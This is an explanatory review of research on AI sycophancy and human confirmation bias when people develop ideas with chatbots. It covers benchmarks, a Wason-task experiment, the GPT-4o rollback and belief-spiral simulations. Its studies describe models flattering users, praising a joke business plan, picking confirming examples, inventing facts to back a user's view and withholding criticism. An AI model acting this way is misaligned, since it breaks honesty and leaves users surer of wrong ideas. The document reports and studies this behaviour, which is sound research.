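# Sycophancy and confirmation bias when people develop ideas with AI

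## What do sycophancy and confirmation bias mean when people work on ideas with AI?

People often bring half-formed ideas to AI chatbots, which tend to agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy. People also tend to look for support for what they already think, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Both tendencies are present when someone uses a chatbot to decide which business to start, which study to run or which design to build. At that stage, people rarely have a fact that would settle the question.

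Batista and Griffiths (2026) open *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with an example in which a user tells Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they would like to write a paper about sycophantic AI and belief formation, and asks for its opinion. The model replies, "This is a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic." The praise may well have been deserved, but we can't tell from the reply alone, because a user with a much weaker idea might have received the same one. In their second example, a user asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer or whether it's just them. The chatbot will probably agree that movies are getting longer, but it would probably also agree if the user asked whether they were getting shorter.

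Ideation, or working on ideas, includes everything from making the first suggestions to choosing one to pursue, and agreement can occur at any stage. For example, a teacher might want to start an after-school club and already lean toward coding.

- **Generating.** The teacher asks for suggestions and mentions the leaning. The list comes back full of variations on a coding club.
- **Developing.** The plan assumes that pupils will stay until five o'clock. The model writes a timetable around that assumption without questioning it.
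- **Evaluating.** The teacher asks what the model thinks of the plan and gets a warmer verdict than the plan has earned.
- **Selecting.** The teacher asks for a comparison with a drama club and a gardening club. The model ranks coding first and supplies the reasons.

The flattering verdict is the easiest of these to notice because it looks like an opinion, whereas few people read a list of suggestions as one. Bias in an early list also affects later steps, because even a fair comparison at the end leaves out any club that was never on the list.

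### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy in an AI is a tendency to agree with, praise or favour the user's view more than it merits. The crudest form is endorsing a belief the user has stated. Another is inflated praise. A less visible form is accepting the user's framing, so that the model builds on a flawed assumption without examining it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls this premise endorsement. The model can also present arguments selectively, giving the teacher four good arguments for coding and leaving out the two against.

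A reply that selects in this way may be accurate in every sentence. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about human flattery, which often embellishes merits and leaves out faults. The paper also notes that human flatterers usually want something and often perform in front of colleagues who may see through the act. An AI system has no career to advance, and its conversations are mostly private, so there is usually no bystander to notice the flattery.

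Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, sorted 70 papers by the behaviour they covered, counting some papers more than once. Most of the papers, 44, dealt with models giving up a correct factual or logical answer in favour of a user's error. Sixteen dealt with framing, selective evidence or omitted alternatives that favour a user's opinion, and 12 with praise for the user's abilities, reasoning or work. These last two groups of behaviour have been studied less, but they matter most to somebody assessing a plan.

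Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% considered it a significant problem in current systems. They reliably recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but not softened feedback or the avoidance of criticism, which could hurt a person with a weak plan just as much. This disagreement affects how models rank on benchmarks. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least.

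Even agreement and praise may need separate treatment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines them as different behaviours, and Ye and colleagues report that researchers can increase or decrease one inside a model without changing the other. A model that no longer praises ideas excessively may therefore still rank the user's favourite first.

### Telling sycophancy from deserved agreement

Some ideas are good, and a model that says so is doing its job. What separates the two cases is a counterfactual: would the assessment change if the user had stated the opposite view? Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this into a measurement. They give a model the same material twice, once with a remark leaning toward an answer and once with a remark leaning away from it, and compare how often the model gives that answer:

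S = log₁₀ [ P(answer | user leans toward it) ÷ P(answer | user leans away from it) ]

(They add a tiny constant to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a model picks the first of two plans in 80 of 100 comparisons when users lean toward it, and in 40 of the same 100 when they lean away from it. The ratio is 2 and S is about 0.3. A score of zero means the user's leaning made no difference.

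The remarks contain no new facts, and the test depends on that. The model should rate the coding club more highly if the teacher mentions that thirty pupils have already signed up, but not if the teacher merely sounds very sure.

In practice, sycophancy is harder to separate from reasonable responses to a user's preference. A teacher who prefers coding may know things about the school that never reach the prompt, so the preference is itself weak evidence. Ye and colleagues report that Atwell and colleagues (2025) count a shift in the model's answer as sycophancy only to the extent that it exceeds the shift a rational reasoner would make on learning the user's opinion. The teacher's taste also matters, because a club is more likely to survive if its organiser enjoys running it, and a model can sensibly take this into account. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the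 border between sycophancy and personalisation remains unclear. One remedy is to state the criterion, since "which club would suit me?" and "which club would draw more pupils?" can have different honest answers.

The counterfactual test also misses indiscriminate praise. A model that calls every idea brilliant, whatever the user appears to think of it, scores zero. Li and colleagues' definition helps because it also covers the quality of the reply. They call a reply sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the reply moved toward that cue, and the move damaged something such as factual grounding, scrutiny of premises or coverage of alternatives. Submitting an idea and hoping for approval can count as a cue. But judging the damage requires an outside standard, such as the opinion of people who don't know whose idea it is. Li and colleagues have so far tried their definition on only 48 items.

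*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that any new claim in a prompt can sway a model, whether or not the user made it. The distinction matters to engineers trying to fix the behaviour, but it matters less to a person asking about their own idea, since most of the claims in the prompt will be theirs.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, the human half of the problem, is much older than AI sycophancy. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological literature, describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to what one already believes. The bias also affects memory, so it has three parts: how people seek, interpret, and remember evidence.

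The first part of confirmation bias is in how people search for evidence. In experiments on judging personality, people asked to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert chose questions to which a "yes" would suggest extroversion, though introverts would also have answered "yes" to some of them. The second part is in how people interpret evidence. Two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. The group that believed she came from a well-off home rated her abilities above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poor one rated them below it. In a study closer to choosing between ideas, people who already preferred one of two brands liked it even more after learning of a feature that both brands shared. The third part is in what people remember. When asked to recall a theory they favoured and the evidence they had seen, people tended to remember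 the two as fitting together better than they had.

Nickerson distinguishes confirmation bias from what a lawyer does. A lawyer builds a one-sided case on purpose, whereas confirmation bias is mostly unwitting and appears even when people have no stake in the answer. His review also reports that people who answer questions tend to go along with whatever hypothesis the questioner seems to hold, so the problem of hearing one's own hypothesis repeated back predates chatbots. This tendency made the personality studies hard to interpret, because the questioner's guess was shaping the evidence.

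*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) is the best-known demonstration of biased search. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with reasons, and Wason said whether each set followed the rule. He told students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

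The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students thought of something narrower, such as "increasing by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Every such set also obeyed the true rule, so every answer was yes. A set like 2, 4, 7 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guess and still gets a yes. Only six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement, after trying an average of eight sets, including many that did not fit their current guess. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, after an average of fewer than four sets. In more than half the cases where Wason rejected a rule, the next set the student tried still fitted it.

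Klayman and Ha (1987) show in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* why it is bad general advice to always try to prove yourself wrong by testing what you don't believe in. They call the students' habit a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases that should hold if it is true. Whether this misleads depends on how the guess relates to the truth. In their example, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual medium works, every commercial succeeds and the manufacturer never finds out about magazines. The guess is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's experiment. But if only prime-time television works, the guess is too broad, and running more commercials reveals the error because the daytime ones fail.

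They also show that positive tests are often more likely than negative ones to expose a mistake. Suppose ten of 100 possible ideas would work, and a person's rule of thumb picks out ten ideas, four of them good. Trying an idea the rule favours exposes a mistake six times in ten, compared with six times in 90 for an idea it rejects, which makes the favoured idea nine times as likely to expose one. In general, when a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as actually have the property in question, this ratio is (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the share of cases with the property. Positive tests are therefore more likely to expose a mistake whenever p is below one half, and presumably fewer than half of ideas are good.

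This defence holds only when an idea can fail a test regardless of what the tester hopes. A commercial that doesn't sell the product has failed, whatever the manufacturer wanted. A chatbot's opinion of the commercial doesn't offer that protection if it is influenced by the manufacturer's hopes, so a habit that works tolerably well in a market works poorly with the chatbot. Batista and Griffiths, who rebuilt Wason's task with a chatbot, argue that even a person with no confirmation bias would be misled.

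### Three effects that look similar

Other problems that can arise when people think with AI are easy to confuse with sycophancy because they may leave the person with the same mediocre idea.

Fixation is getting stuck on an early idea or example so that alternatives do not come to mind. It does not require believing that the idea is good. The teacher could find the coding club dull and still be unable to think of anything else. The idea that blocks the others could also have come from the model.

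Persuading someone to adopt the model's own view is the opposite of sycophancy, as when a model that favours gardening clubs changes the teacher's mind. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand and check whether the advice follows it, which they cannot do if a study records only people's final opinions.

Sameness is a property of many users' ideas taken together. If a thousand teachers consult the same model and half of them end up with gardening clubs, the range of clubs has shrunk, though each teacher may be pleased with the result. Pure sycophancy would work against this, since the model would repeat each teacher's own leanings, which differ. A model can do some of both, for instance by praising whatever club name a teacher proposes and then suggesting the same activities to everyone.

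### Why models agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the first model to produce answers that score well. If raters like agreement, the first model learns to agree. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* credits Perez and colleagues (2022) with introducing sycophancy as a systematic bias that results from this method. According to *PARROT* (2025), Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that preference models trained on human comparisons gave extra weight to answers that matched users' beliefs.

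A public case of sycophancy occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

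Some of that support went to business ideas. The replies that users reported, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), included praise for a plan to sell excrement on a stick. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* traces the story to a widely shared Reddit post, in which the model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. One user's account of a joke pitch is weak evidence of how often people with serious plans got similar replies, but it does show that the model could praise an absurd idea. Under OpenAI's own Model Spec at the time, which described how its models should behave, they were supposed to give constructive feedback on users' ideas and avoid acting like "a sponge that doles out praise".

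OpenAI's update had added a training reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It presented this as an early assessment and did not publish the data behind it.

OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

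## How strongly do AI models favour ideas their users already like?

In October 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which included the kind of sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. They asked five AI assistants to comment on a text, then asked again with one added sentence about the user's attitude to it. Because the text stayed the same, its quality could not explain a change in the comments.

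### The feedback test

The texts were arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The extra sentence told the assistant that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it, or had not written it. GPT-4 then judged whether the assistant's comments were more positive than its comments on the same text without the extra sentence. The researchers call the percentage of texts that received more positive comments the "feedback positivity".

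Suppose that 100 proposals for after-school clubs go through this test, with these invented results:

| Sentence added to the request | Proposals that got warmer comments than the baseline (invented) |
|---|---|
| I really like the proposal | 80 of 100 |
| I wrote the proposal | 70 of 100 |
| I did not write the proposal | 40 of 100 |
| I really dislike the proposal | 15 of 100 |

The scores for liking and disliking differ by 65 points. A model that ignored the extra sentence would still score above zero in every row, because its comments vary a little each time, but its scores would be about equal across rows. The score measures how often the comments got warmer, not by how much, so a model could score 80 with comments that were only slightly warmer or with rave reviews.

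Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 frequently gave warmer comments on a text when the user liked it or had written it, and colder ones when the user disliked it. The result shows that the problem existed well before the GPT-4o update, but not how large it is today.

### Models from late 2026

The most recent measurements come from *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, in which Parikh (2026) tested 106 models up to early October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The test covers 20 personal decisions, half of them matters of taste and half weightier, such as which job offer to take. The models may answer only yes or no. Parikh asks about both options in every decision so that a model's own leaning toward one cancels out.

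One of the neutral questions is "Is the startup the better choice?" If the user first says "I've settled on the startup", the model is more likely to say yes. Across all the decisions, statements like this raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, and they raised it in 105 of the 106 models.

Other ways of revealing the same preference had quite different effects. Models agreed 48% of the time when the question was neutral, 41% when the user said "The startup is the better choice, right?" and 68% when the user said "The startup is the better choice, maybe?" In five of six model families, adding "right?" lowered agreement in the newest releases but not in the oldest. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 percentage points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option.

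So newer models have not simply learned to discount what the user wants. Parikh suggests that developers may have trained them on requests phrased much like "…, right?". If so, a benchmark that always used this phrasing would make the problem look fixed, even though the same models still gave way to a hesitant user. The size of the resistance also depends on how the neutral question is worded. It averages 7 points above, but it is 17 points if the neutral question is "Should I go with the startup?" and only about 1 point if it names both offers.

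Parikh also tested four open models at successive stages of training, and agreement with a stated preference grew in all four after the later stages. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect rose from 19 to 42 points when the model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This fits the usual explanation that sycophancy comes from training on ratings.

Other reports on recent models reach different conclusions. Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in mid-2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in a Russian news report whose title means "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more", describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average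 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse, including agreeing with users. Both reports may be right, since Parikh's results show that a model can improve on one phrasing and not on another.

### Praise that the work has not earned

Praise that a model gives to everyone needs a different test. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compare the praise in a reply with the praise that the contribution deserved:

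excess praise = max(0, P − W)

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

P is the amount of praise in the reply, and W is the amount that was warranted. V is the quality of the contribution, from 0 to 1, and E is the quality expected from that person. σ is an S-shaped function that stops warranted praise from growing without limit. The researchers fitted the constants α, β₀ and β₁ to human judgments of which replies praised too much. They calculate the excess separately for praise of the person, their effort and the result, then take a weighted sum.

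The comparison with expected ability matters because the same praise can be kind to one person and absurd to another. A five-year-old who gets a simple sum right has a V of 1 and an E of perhaps 0.2, so "Great job" is fine. An engineer's E might be 0.95, so the same answer earns hardly any praise.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 12.0% of its replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rates varied greatly by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of answers to chemistry questions and 41.9% of answers to moral questions, and GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on the moral questions. In one exchange, a teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude said it had "a poetic, contemplative quality". Praise for insight was excessive more often than any other kind of praise.

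The six subjects did not include business plans or research proposals. Such ideas are more like the moral questions than the chemistry ones because they have no answer key, so the higher rates are probably the better guide, though this is an inference. The rates also depend on who judges what is "excessive". When two experienced schoolteachers labelled replies independently, they agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less with the researchers (0.45).

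Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise barely tracked quality. When they sorted GPT-5.4's exchanges into ten groups by how much praise each warranted, the warranted amount grew nearly 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, while the praise GPT-5.4 actually gave grew about fourfold. Adding "What do you think?" after the same contribution made excessive praise more common in all four models. The rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7% in Qwen3 and from 10.0% to 13.9% in Claude.

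### When a change of answer is reasonable

Many sycophancy tests count how often a model changes its answer after the user gives an opinion, even though the opinion may be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with this by asking models for probabilities and comparing them with the result of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) · P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) · P(X) + P(E given not X) · P(not X)]

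Suppose a model gives a teacher's coding club a 40% chance of filling its places. The teacher then writes that the club should fill because a neighbouring school's coding club has a waiting list. Asked separately, the model puts the chance of such a waiting list at 60% if the teacher's club is going to fill and 20% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the club will fill is now 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 67%, so the model's answer to "will it fill?" should change from no to yes. A simple count of answers that change after a user gives an opinion would include this one as sycophancy.

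The plain count of changed answers can also miss sycophancy. Suppose the model gives a 67% chance that the club will fill based on the evidence alone, 75% if the prompt adds that someone named Maria believes it will, and 85% if the prompt instead adds "I believe the club will fill". The answer is yes all three times, so the count is zero, even though the estimate is ten points higher only because the opinion is the user's rather than Maria's.

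Atwell and colleagues use these three conditions: no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's own. They measure shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p, which makes changes near 0% and 100% comparable with changes in the middle. The rise from 75% to 85% is a shift of 0.64.

GPT-4o mini's answer moved by 0.398 when the user gave an opinion and by 0.323 when a third party did, so only 0.075 of the shift was specific to the user. A test without the third party would have overstated the model's sycophancy by a factor of about five. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the user-specific shift was 0.624, and a third party's opinion moved the answer slightly away from that opinion.

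They also measured how far each stated probability was from the one Bayes' rule gives. If a model had already adjusted its probability too much in response to the evidence, the user's opinion mostly increased the error. If it had adjusted too little, the opinion usually reduced the error, though by luck rather than better reasoning.

The third-party control is weaker when the idea is the user's own, because the user may know more about it than Maria does. A teacher knows the pupils and Maria may not, so part of the user-specific shift could be reasonable. The tasks also differed from ideation, as they involved predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The models were small or are now old, and the most recent was Claude Haiku 4.5.

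### Chat history, memory and emotion

Tests usually begin with an empty chat, whereas a person developing an idea has often been talking to the same assistant for weeks. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In each case, forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile, a short summary of the student that a model had extracted from the chats. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

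| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are estimates from a regression. Other results from the study count against the explanation that the models flattered students based on what they had learned about them. Chats with no personal content raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sycophancy did not differ significantly with how accurately a model could describe a student's personality. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction had a larger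 effect than the personal details. Commercial memory features may work differently, and all five models date from 2025.

Personal knowledge did matter in a second task, in which two of the models explained political policies. Their explanations matched a student's own politics more closely when the model could infer those politics.

Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, who both work in academic publishing, extend the worry to research in an essay for The Scholarly Kitchen. They argue that an assistant which has adapted to a researcher may start to choose evidence, interpretations and counterarguments through that researcher's frame. Web search might not help, because the assistant can word its searches in the researcher's terms and miss work that uses unfamiliar vocabulary. They don't measure this effect, and the main study they describe, by Jain and colleagues, tested personal dilemmas and political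 explanations, not research ideas. A commenter on the essay objected that science can benefit from strong individual biases if researchers have different ones. That is a fair point about science as a whole, but it doesn't help a researcher whose hypothesis is wrong.

A user's mood also affects how much criticism they get. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, first asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator" in 200 posts from the same Reddit forum. They then sent each post as the user's own message. Depending on the model, between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the posts that received a critical verdict the first time received none the second time. Part of this gap may not be sycophancy, since the first request asked for an evaluation and the second didn't.

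The comparison between moods avoids that problem because it keeps the user's message the same and adds only a line of background about how the user has been feeling. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by a further 12.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy.

Li, Menon and colleagues also used 400 posts stating unpopular opinions. With these, when the user was in a negative mood, the models rarely switched from disagreeing to agreeing, and more often stopped taking a position. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63.2 points. A user sharing an idea could easily mistake such a reply for a lack of objections. Most of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody in the study asked about a plan.

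### The problem with using AI to detect flattery

Most of these figures rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies in place of human raters. In the feedback test, GPT-4 judged comments from five assistants, including GPT-4 itself. A judge that shares the tendency being studied may fail to detect it, so Parikh restricted models to yes or no answers instead of using a judge. But a "no" might be a refusal to choose rather than a disagreement.

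Judges can also mistake politeness for flattery. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to first show that the writer had listened and then use more positive phrasing. A measure of social sycophancy flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. A colleague who acknowledges an idea's appeal before explaining why it will fail could therefore score worse than one who is curt.

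The judge in the memory study matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain a 45-point rise, but they could create or hide a 4-point rise.

Vennemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 whole conversations and asked it to rate the sycophancy. They scored the ratings by how often a reply with excessive praise ranked above one without, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.70, and their own measure scored 0.92. They had fitted their measure to their own labels, so the fairer comparison uses labels from two schoolteachers, on which GPT-5.4 again scored 0.70 and their measure scored 0.84. Their measure also uses a language model to find and grade the praise in each sentence and to estimate the ability expected of each person, but a formula, not the model, determines whether the praise was excessive.

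## How can agreement raise confidence without bringing a person closer to the truth?

Batista and Griffiths show that an agreeable chatbot can mislead someone who has neither a love of praise nor confirmation bias. In their account, even a perfectly rational user with no stake in the answer can grow surer of a wrong idea if the chatbot picks examples to fit what the user has said and the user doesn't know this is happening.

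### Examples that come from the user's own guess

In this model, a user is trying to work out a pattern in the world. The user has seen one piece of evidence, d₀, and finds some hypotheses more believable than others. The user mentions one hypothesis, h*, to a chatbot, which replies with an example.

An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and takes its examples from whatever process is really at work. After n examples, the user's belief in any hypothesis h is:

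p(h given d₀, …, dₙ) ∝ p(h given d₀) × p(d₁ given h) × … × p(dₙ given h)

where each new d comes from p(d given the true process)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each example multiplies the belief in a hypothesis by the probability of that example under the hypothesis. Over many examples, belief concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts the real process. If one of the hypotheses is exactly right, belief in it approaches 100%.

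A sycophantic chatbot takes its examples from the user's hypothesis instead:

p(h given d₀, d₁) ∝ p(h given d₀) × p(d₁ given h)

where d₁ comes from p(d given h*)

The two cases differ only in where the examples come from, which the user can't see, so the user does the same calculation in both. The mistake is to treat d₁ as independent evidence. A chatbot that only illustrates the user's guess would produce the same examples whichever hypothesis was true, so a user who knew this would not change any of their beliefs.

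A small version of Wason's number puzzle shows how fast the error can grow. Suppose a hidden rule produces sets of three numbers, and the user is considering two candidates for it. "All even", the true rule, allows any three even numbers from 2 to 20, in any order and with repeats, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 triples. "Rising by 2" allows only eight of these, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The user starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against "rising by 2".

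If each rule produces its triples at random, the triple 2-4-6 has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. Each triple that rises by 2 therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow rule over the broad one by 125.

| Latest triple | Odds on "rising by 2" | Belief in "rising by 2" |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2-4-6 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 8-10-12 | 15.6 to 1 | 94% |
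| 14-16-18 | 1,953 to 1 | 99.95% |

If the user mentioned "rising by 2" after seeing 2-4-6, and the chatbot then chose the other two triples to match, the user's confidence in that narrow rule rose from 11% to 99.95% without any new information. An unbiased source would almost certainly have prevented this, because 992 of the 1,000 even triples don't rise by 2, and any one of them, such as 14-2-8, would have refuted the rule.

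Something similar could happen to the teacher who wants to start a coding club. If the teacher says that pupils are keen on coding, the chatbot might describe three schools where coding clubs filled up. All three stories could be true and fit the teacher's theory, but they also fit the theory that pupils will join any free club that runs until their parents finish work. The teacher would have learned more from a story about a full gardening club.

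### Why the average belief does not move

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, averaged over many users, sycophantic examples leave beliefs exactly where they were:

average of p(h given d₀, d₁) = p(h given d₀)

The average weights each possible new belief by the probability of the example that leads to it. In the model, a user voices hypothesis h* with probability p(h* given d₀), the user's degree of belief in it. The chatbot then produces d₁ with probability p(d₁ given h*). Multiplying these probabilities and summing over hypotheses gives the overall probability of d₁. That sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, and the average equals the belief users had before the chat.

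In the number puzzle, suppose 9,000 users have seen 2-4-6 and give the narrow rule, "rising by 2", a one in nine (11.1%) chance. A thousand of them name that rule and get another triple that rises by 2. The other 8,000 name "all even" and get a random even triple, which happens to rise by 2 for 64 of them. Now 1,064 users are 94% confident in the narrow rule and 7,936 have ruled it out. Average confidence in it across all 9,000 is still 11.1%.

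All 9,000 people are now more certain, but as a group they are no closer to the truth. If the chatbot had been unbiased and the true rule the same, only about 72 of them would have seen another triple that rises by 2, and the group's average belief in the wrong rule would have fallen below 1%.

The exact balance depends on users voicing hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone instead named the rule they thought more likely, the average would drift toward the early favourite, whether or not it was right.

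### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people recruited online, who each did a version of Wason's task with GPT-5.1. In this version the chatbot supplied the triples, so a participant's habit of choosing confirming tests could not cause the result. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants saw 2-4-6, wrote down a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They did the same after each of two more triples.

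The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions:

| Condition | Instructions to the chatbot | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Show even triples from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Show even triples that break the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise the person's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Show even triples that fit the guess | 8.4% |
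| Default | Run the task, with no further instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The other comparisons are much less certain. As the theory predicts, people who saw confirming examples did worse than people who saw disconfirming ones, but the 5.7 percentage point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). People who used the default model did worse than those who saw disconfirming examples by 8.2 points, which was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

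The paper calls the default and confirming conditions statistically equivalent, but its test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points either way. That is twice the default model's discovery rate, so the label means little here. The agreeable chatbot's apparent advantage over the default one is also uncertain, since roughly 12 people made the discovery with the agreeable chatbot and six with the default, out of about 100 in each condition.

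Random examples beat examples chosen to break the guess, possibly because a triple that breaks one narrow guess can suggest another. The paper's example of a disconfirming triple for "increases by 2" is 2-8-14, which could easily lead someone to guess "increases by the same amount each time". A random triple such as 14-2-8 rules out both guesses.

The results for confidence are clearer. Between the first guess and the last, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming examples and by 5.4 with the default model. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming examples and by 56.8 with random ones. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers.

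Some people may have given up because losing that much confidence is unpleasant. In the random condition, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. If the people who left were the most confused, the random condition looks better than it should. But this can't explain the main result, because even if 16% of that group had left and all of them would have failed, its discovery rate would still have been about 25%. The confidence figures are harder to correct because nobody knows how the missing people would have rated their confidence.

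A number puzzle is also very different from developing an idea. It has a hidden right answer, the stakes are low, and the median participant finished in under six minutes. Someone planning a club or a study mostly gets reasons from a chatbot, not random samples, and can look for evidence elsewhere. Batista and Griffiths note that in creative work, users often want the chatbot to follow their lead. They also can't say why the default model behaved as it did. It may have been trained to please, or it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

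Advice on ordinary decisions may also work differently. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no evidence that chats with a default model polarised people's confidence. So the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in people, but not how often it does when they work on ideas.

### Belief spirals in an ideal reasoner

All the triples in the confirming condition were genuine examples of the true rule, but chatbots can also make things up. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated both kinds of sycophancy over conversations of 100 rounds. The conversation is about a yes-or-no question on which the user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

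1. The user states an opinion, voicing each side as often as they believe it.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial round, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
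4. The user applies Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

The researchers set how often the chatbot backs whatever the user said last, and it does not promote any belief of its own.

Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). An undecided user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once the reports in its favour outnumber those against it by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral, and ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy to see how often it happened.

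Users rarely become certain of something false with an impartial chatbot. The standard formula for random walks gives a chance of at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher when only one round in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half of all conversations when every round was. In that extreme case, the facts no longer matter, and the opinions voiced early on determine which side the user becomes certain of.

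In a comparison, the chatbot made random claims unrelated to the user's opinion. Those conversations also produced spirals, but significantly fewer at every level, so inventing facts did not by itself cause the full effect.

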